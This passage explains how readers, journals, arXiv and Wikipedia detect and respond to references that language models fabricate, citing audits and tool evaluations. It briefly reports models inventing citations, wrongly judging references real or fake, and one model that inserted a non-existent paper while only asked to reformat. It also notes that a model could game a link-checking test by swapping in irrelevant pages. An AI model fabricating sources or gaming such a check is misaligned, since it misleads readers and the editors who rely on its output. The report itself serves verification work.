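A reader without time to check every reference can check a random sample. If 10 percent of the references are bad, each one has a 90 percent chance of being good. The chance that ten are all good is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so checking ten will find at least one bad reference 65 percent of the time. In general:

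chance of finding at least one bad reference = 1 − (1 − share that are bad)ⁿ

Here n is the number of references checked.

| Share of references that are bad | Chance of finding one in 10 checks | Chance of finding one in 22 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 36% | 114 |
| 5% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | 7 |

The formula suits long lists. In a short list, each reference found to be good makes the next one more likely to be bad. If 3 of 30 references are bad, checking 10 gives a 72 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 16 gives at least a 90 percent chance.

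Checking a random sample of references works well when a model has written most of the list, but it can easily miss a single false reference in an otherwise accurate list. If one of 50 references is false, a random sample of ten will include it only 20 percent of the time. Lists with a single false reference may be common. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) collected the 807 false references that organisers had identified in 647 papers rejected by ICLR 2026, an AI conference. That is about 1.2 per paper, though the organisers may have missed some.

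A list can contain many bad references even when a sample of it turns up none. If 13 percent of a long list were bad, 22 random checks would miss every bad reference about 5 percent of the time. The sample must also be random, because Chen and colleagues found that the first references in a model's list were the most accurate. One fabricated citation is a good reason to check all the others.

### How checking software works

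SourceVerify, CiteAudit and CiteTracer automate much of the first four steps. They can detect fabricated and corrupted citations, but they don't check whether a source supports the claim.

The software first splits each reference into authors, title, year and other fields. PDFs make this difficult because a reference may continue across a column or page break. Li and colleagues, who built CiteTracer, found that a program using fixed rules extracted the authors correctly from 85.6 percent of references. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2 percent.

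Next, the software searches for a matching work. SourceVerify searches OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and DOI registries. CiteTracer first checks its stored records, then follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it finds a record that confirms the reference.

The software then compares the fields. It has to accept harmless differences, such as "J. Oeppen" for "Jim Oeppen", without accepting a different author. SourceVerify distinguishes fields that contradict the record from fields it can't confirm.

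Finally, the software classifies the reference. CiteAudit has two verdicts, real and fake, and can call a reference fake because of one wrong field. CiteTracer adds "potential" for unresolved cases, and SourceVerify has a category for references that need a human check. These extra categories are useful for genuine works that no database lists, such as some local pamphlets.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser trained a program to judge a reference without searching for it, using features of its text such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the title. The program was right 79 percent of the time. Few authors and a recent year make a reference look more suspicious, which could count against a new article by a single local historian.

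### How often the software is wrong

*Predictable Confabulations* tested SourceVerify on 288 references. Four people judged whether the works were real, giving 301 ratings because some references had two raters. SourceVerify agreed with 94.4 percent of the ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one error, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author.

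| SourceVerify's verdict | Ratings | Rated as real |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 75 | 75 |
| Verified with error | 61 | 61 |
| Needs human check | 66 | 14 |
| Unverified | 99 | 3 |

SourceVerify's approval was therefore reliable in this test, but about one in ten of the references it did not approve were real. Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in the result, but these figures use only the other four authors' ratings. The references were on modern subjects, so SourceVerify may fail to confirm real works more often in history.

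Naser found a similar rate of false alarms. A language model with web search, rather than a person, checked 75 references that Naser's software had classed as false and judged 8 of them to be real.

False alarms can badly distort a study that counts every unmatched reference as false. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 references in AI survey papers and labelled 939 of them, or 17 percent, "phantoms". A later version of the paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, attributed most of the failures to garbled text. Only 48 references, less than 1 percent of the total, had no recognisable match.

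Denny and colleagues checked their results by hand. They began with 113,588 references in computing education papers, which software and a first round of screening reduced to 464 suspicious ones. They confirmed only 30 of these as fabricated. Many of the others had real errors, such as missing authors, but the researchers counted a reference as fabricated only if they could prove that it contained false information. In an earlier stage, 229 of 828 flagged references were correct in the published PDF and had errors only in the digital library's copy of the text.

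In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their own software with chatbots and GPTZero, a commercial checker. The table shows the results for references from real papers.

| Checker | False references missed, out of 467 | Genuine references flagged as fake, out of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 23 (5%) | 149 (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 116 (25%) | 412 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 118 (25%) | 756 (26%) |
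| GPTZero | 129 (28%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 101 (22%) | 1,379 (48%) |

Even CiteAudit's 5 percent false alarm rate is a problem when few references are false. In a list of 100 with 10 false references, CiteAudit would flag nine or ten of the false ones and about five genuine ones. With only one false reference, it would still flag about five genuine ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

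CiteTracer did better in its developers' own test, with references that Li and colleagues had altered in known ways. It accepted only 2 of 1,156 false references as real and flagged 34 of 1,023 genuine ones (3 percent) as false. When it read the references from PDFs, the false alarm rate rose to 7 percent.

In a separate test on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as false, CiteTracer labelled 929 false and 28 unresolved. The set contained no genuine references, so the test could not show how often CiteTracer flags genuine ones. Li and colleagues advise editors to check every flagged reference by hand before making a decision.

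### Asking another model to check

Some recent chatbots are good at detecting false references. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 accepted 36 of the 1,156 false references as real, or 3 percent, and marked 6 percent of the genuine ones as false. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 448 of the false ones, or 39 percent. These references were supplied as separate fields. When GPT-5.5 had to read them from PDFs, it accepted 9 percent of the false ones.

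A chatbot's accuracy in one test may not carry over to another. Shi and colleagues also ran a test with false references they had constructed, in which GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94 percent of them. With references from real papers, the figures were 48 and 26 percent respectively. These chatbots behaved very differently in the two tests, although Shi and colleagues describe the tests as consistent. One reason may be that the chatbots did not reliably search, even when told to.

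Chatbots may also treat a lack of evidence as proof that a reference is false. Li and colleagues included 271 unresolved references, and GPT-5.5 called 174 of them false. For 180 of the 271, the researchers had invented a detail, such as a page range, that no database could confirm or contradict. GPT-5.5 was therefore often correct that a reference contained an error, but it lacked the evidence to conclude this.

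Searching the web can cause the opposite mistake, which is accepting a fake paper as real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, about the paper with 43 citations, it said the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

A reader can also ask several models for references on a topic and keep those that more than one supplies. In Naser's audit, 16.5 percent of works named by only one model were real, compared with 87.4 percent of those named by two and over 90 percent of those named by three or more. Some of this agreement may come from the lists of real papers that Naser gave the models. The method also favours famous works, since perhaps only one model will have retained a little-known parish study.

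Models can check links more reliably with a suitable tool. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* introduced urlhealth, a program that automates the paper's test for invented web addresses. With it, GPT-5.1 reduced its share of broken links from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept suggesting addresses the tool had already flagged. The test counted only whether links worked, so a model could have improved its score by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't contain the claim.

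Rao and Callison-Burch also built clibib, which uses an identifier to fetch a work's publication details without a language model. When models revised their references using these details, the share with every field correct rose from 51 to 78 percent. But if the identifier belongs to an unrelated article, clibib fetches that article's details.

The safest way to use a chatbot is to ask it for evidence instead of a verdict. It can look for the publisher's page, a library record or the journal's table of contents, which the reader can open. For the last step, the reader can give the chatbot the full text, ask for the exact passage and page number, and check that the passage is there.

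## What gets past editors, and the rules meant to stop it

Editors can make the same checks before publishing a paper, but many false references still reach readers. Two large studies from May 2026 gave very different estimates of how many.

### Counting false references in 2.5 million papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the study that found invented references favour prominent scholars, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Zhao, Yin and colleagues took the papers from four collections. Three host preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers used a random tenth of its recent papers.

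They first searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each cited title, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1 percent. They then used a language model to help remove references to news articles and other non-academic works, and to correct titles that software had extracted badly. This left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar. It can list works that don't exist, so when a title appeared only in other papers' references, they accepted it only if at least three papers cited it.

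Many of the remaining references were real works that the search had missed. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the researchers treated the earlier share as the normal level of error and attributed the later increase to language models.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references were unmatched in 2022 and 14 in 1,000 in 2025. The estimate would then be 4 fabricated references per 1,000, but nobody could tell which 4 of the 14 they were. The chance that any one unmatched reference was fabricated would be:

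increase ÷ (increase + earlier rate) = 4 ÷ (4 + 10) = 29 percent

The method can therefore estimate the total without showing that any particular reference is false. Works that no catalogue lists, such as a local society's pamphlet, would not raise the estimate because they would go unmatched in both years.

| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
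|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated citations in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data ended in August, so they projected the last few months from a growth curve. "Roughly 150,000" would better reflect the estimate's precision.

SSRN's rate matters most for historians because SSRN is the only one of the four collections that covers the humanities. But its August figures, 767 fabricated references at a rate of 1.91 percent, imply a total of only about 40,000 references that month, a tenth of its monthly average since 2020. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the August rate comes from an unusually small set of papers.

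The estimate assumes that the normal level of error would have stayed the same without language models. If authors had started citing more obscure works, or catalogues had become slower to add new ones, part of the increase would have another cause. Language models are the more likely explanation, because arXiv papers whose abstracts resembled AI writing had more unmatched references. The estimate may also be too low, because the researchers left out the 18.2 percent of references that had no title, and a real title with the wrong authors or year would pass their test.

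Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On SSRN, the share of papers with up to 10 percent of their references unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 2.0 points. An editor who looks for wholly invented reference lists will therefore miss most of the affected papers.

### What moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's volunteer moderators screen submissions, although nobody asks them to check every reference. Yin and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that by August 2025, 2.2 percent of their references were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8 percent of fabricated references got through.

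Journals don't catch many of the rest. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. This figure covers only accepted papers, so it leaves out any that journals rejected because of their references. Of 9,245 preprints with unmatched references, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings by December 2025.

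Other evidence suggests that publishers stop many false references before publication. Naddaf and Quill report that software from Grounded AI, a company that checks citations, flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, said she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

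A journal's reputation is only a rough guide to whether its references are real. In PubMed Central, the tenth of journals with the most scientific impact had the lowest rates of fabricated references, and the bottom tenth had the highest. Yin and colleagues found no clear trend among the journals in between.

### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second study as a letter to *The Lancet*, a medical journal. They checked 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a non-existent work. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

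Their software fetched the record for each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compared it with the reference. If the two differed, it searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of them listed the work, and as an ordinary error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports a precision of 91 percent. About 9 percent of the references flagged as fabricated may therefore be genuine.

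CIDRAP and The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* both report that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch reports 4,406 references, apparently because two digits were swapped.

Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, a 2025 article on surgery had 18 among the 30 references that the team checked. Each of the 18 fitted the article's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors. Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a fabrication rate 57 percent higher than other papers.

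Publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the affected papers by February 2026, so readers of nearly all these papers had no warning. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and many publishers probably didn't know about the problem, so this doesn't show that they refused to act.

Topaz and colleagues accept that language models may not explain the whole increase. Paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) may have become more active, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may also have contributed.

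### Why the two rates are not comparable

The *Lancet* audit's main figure is the share of papers with a false reference, while Yin and colleagues give shares of references that are false. A paper with 40 references has 40 chances to include a false one, so the share of papers will usually be higher.

The two rates still differ widely when expressed in the same units. At the end of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so the rate was 51.3 in about 390,000 references, or 0.013 percent. Yin and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is 0.27 percent, about 20 times as high.

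Much of the gap probably comes from missing or broken identifiers. The audit could check only 97.1 million of 126 million references, apparently because the rest had no working identifier. Invented references often lack one, as Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o showed. The audit also had to identify each fabricated reference individually, while Yin and colleagues counted the whole increase in unmatched titles, whatever its cause. The audit's count is therefore probably much too low. Both studies, however, found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

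A smaller analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI also points to a higher rate than the audit's. Naddaf and Quill report that software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025, on all subjects and from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one apparently non-existent work, or about one in 62 of the whole sample. In another 22, the references they checked were genuine. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

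### Two cases that reached publication

Late in 2025, Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. Like the Hong Kong fertility paper, it dealt with population statistics and came from a respected institution. The World Bank publishes many official statistics, so readers tend to trust its figures and may be less likely to check the references in its papers.

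A librarian named Waite found the second case, an article about mental health after bowel surgery in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. According to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026), 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The author, Marie Atallah, said she had submitted the wrong list and that a brain injury had contributed to the error. She then supplied a second list, which had more works that did not exist, and a third with real ones.

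Even with a new reference list, an editor would have to check that the sources contain the article's claims before judging it reliable, because a writer can find real works on a subject after writing the text.

### What journals and preprint servers do

Publishers respond differently when they find a false reference in a submission. The table combines statements to Retraction Watch and to Naddaf and Quill.

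| Publisher or journal | Response |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author, and usually rejects it if false references are more than a small proportion or undermine the paper |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions |
| Wiley | May ask the author about minor problems |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting it |

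The last of these is a Taylor & Francis journal, so an editor can be stricter than the publisher requires. Most publishers also make authors disclose AI use. Editors can use the disclosure to decide where to look, but it doesn't make references more accurate. Yin and colleagues cite a March 2026 study in which He and Bu concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the growth of AI-assisted writing.

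arXiv has the most severe penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who heads its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the statement, which gives hallucinated references as an example. After the ban, a reputable journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). The peer review requirement applies in some cases, he said, and usually ends after three papers.

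arXiv finds suspect papers through software and complaints from readers. It normally holds all the co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission. Sigurðsson said that detection tools soon go out of date because AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

arXiv's high standard of proof protects authors whose genuine sources are hard to find, but it also limits what arXiv can catch, because an obscure title that matches nothing in a catalogue is not incontrovertible evidence. Research integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

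arXiv moderators have little time for each paper. Nearly 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026). Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two papers a month. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions still rose from about 40,000 in September to 42,000 in October. One physicist pointed out that co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

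These totals can't show whether the ban has reduced false references. Yin and colleagues' data ended nine months before the ban began, so their 78.8 percent figure applies to arXiv under the earlier system. Repeating their method on papers from before and after May 2026 would be a fair test if it accounted for the cap and other changes that year.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia relies on volunteers instead of peer reviewers, and anyone can add text. Editors normally spend a week discussing whether to delete an article. In August 2025 they adopted a faster procedure for some AI-generated articles. One editor said in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that they did so because people could produce false content faster than editors could delete it.

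A Wikipedia administrator can now delete an article immediately if it contains fabricated citations or a phrase that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives two examples of such citations, which are non-existent papers and beetle research cited in a computer science article.

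An article based on the specimen passage could qualify, because the study it cites does not exist. But if the article cited a real study of the same town, and that study did not contain the figures, an administrator would see a relevant source and probably leave the article alone. The rule therefore works best against obvious fabrications.

Until March 2026, the guideline only stopped editors from using AI to write new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). On 20 March, editors voted 40 to 2 to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite any article text on English Wikipedia, including text in existing articles. There are two exceptions, which let editors use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions (Boing Boing, 2026, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated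 content*). Both uses can still introduce errors. The guideline warns that a model can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it, and the translations that Lebleu checked contained swapped sources.

To enforce the ban, editors have to recognise AI text. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists clues such as stray formatting codes and exaggerated claims about a subject's importance. It also says that people who rarely use language models do little better than chance at recognising AI text. In one study it describes, experienced users identified 90 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of human ones as AI.

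According to the advice page, editors should not treat the signs as the problem to fix. If an editor removed only the inflated language from a paragraph that gives a false death rate for a town, the false rate would remain and be harder to notice. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* reports that the March guideline also warns against acting on style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

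Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* also allows any editor to undo the contributions of someone who has repeatedly added AI text, without reviewing each one. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check that the cited sources support it. This saves time, because a false paragraph that takes seconds to add may take hours to check, but it will also remove some accurate text.

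The vote shows that editors wanted the ban, but not that it works. A fair test would take random samples of new text from before and after March 2026 and count the citations that fail verification.

### Asking for the passage behind each claim

Wiki Education's approach comes closest to the fifth step of the manual check, finding the claim in the source. Its earlier review of 178 flagged articles found that unsupported citations were far more common than invented works. Since mid-2025 it has told participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia and has run their edits through the detector Pangram.

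If the detector Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that the contributor must then confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it. If they can, the text can go back. The flag only determines which text needs checking, so an honest writer who is wrongly flagged loses some time but can restore the text.

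Wiki Education's *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?* advises teachers checking a student's draft to open the source, look for the specific information, and ask for a page number if they can't find it easily. A common sign of AI text is a claim that generally fits the source but doesn't seem to have come from it.

The share of student work that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10 percent. The timing suggests that Wiki Education's measures helped, but they included training, videos and automatic emails as well as the quoting rule, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed. The fall also doesn't prove that fewer citations fail, because some students may have learned to disguise chatbot text, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

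A chatbot can also invent a supporting quotation, so someone still has to open at least some of the sources, but a quotation makes that check much quicker. For a historical statistic, the contributor could copy the table row with its headings, which would show the place, period and unit as well as the number.

### Retraction or correction

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. arXiv also argued in its statement that readers can't trust anything in a paper if its authors didn't check a model's output.

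Others think the response should depend on how much the paper relies on the reference. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that it matters how far the citation supports the results. Topaz would retract a paper if false references are central to its conclusions, but would correct it if there are only a couple and they are incidental. He thinks many of the incidental ones are honest mistakes by people who did not check what an AI tool gave them.

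Intent is hard to judge from a reference list. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes an author who gave a model a list of correct references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a non-existent paper and listed the user as a co-author. The post still criticises the NeurIPS board for saying that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because, it argues, this tolerates some fictional evidence.

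Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, propose a stricter standard for papers whose data are the studies they cite, as can be the case in a review article. They would class inventing such a study as misconduct because it amounts to fabricating data, Naddaf and Quill report. The same reasoning applies to population history. If an article compares death rates in ten towns and the source for one of them does not exist, the false reference has supplied part of the evidence, unlike a false reference for a passing remark about the history of parish registers.

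Judging each case by the role of the reference is fairer than automatic retraction. Journals retract a paper to warn readers not to rely on any of its findings, so retracting a sound parish study over one fabricated reference that its findings don't depend on would discredit good figures. Automatic retraction would also need a person to check every case first, because about 360 of the 4,046 references the audit counted as fabricated may be real. But retraction is still justified when a paper's main evidence doesn't exist, even if the mistake was honest, because the conclusion then has no support.

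The strongest argument for automatic retraction is that it would deter authors, who currently face little risk of any consequence. Almost none of the papers in the audit had received even a correction. Hosseini says journals owe readers a public correction even if the false reference doesn't affect the findings. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* also notified the scholars whose names appeared in false citations. One of them, Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she had seen such citations in students' work but was surprised to hear from an editor about one that named her.
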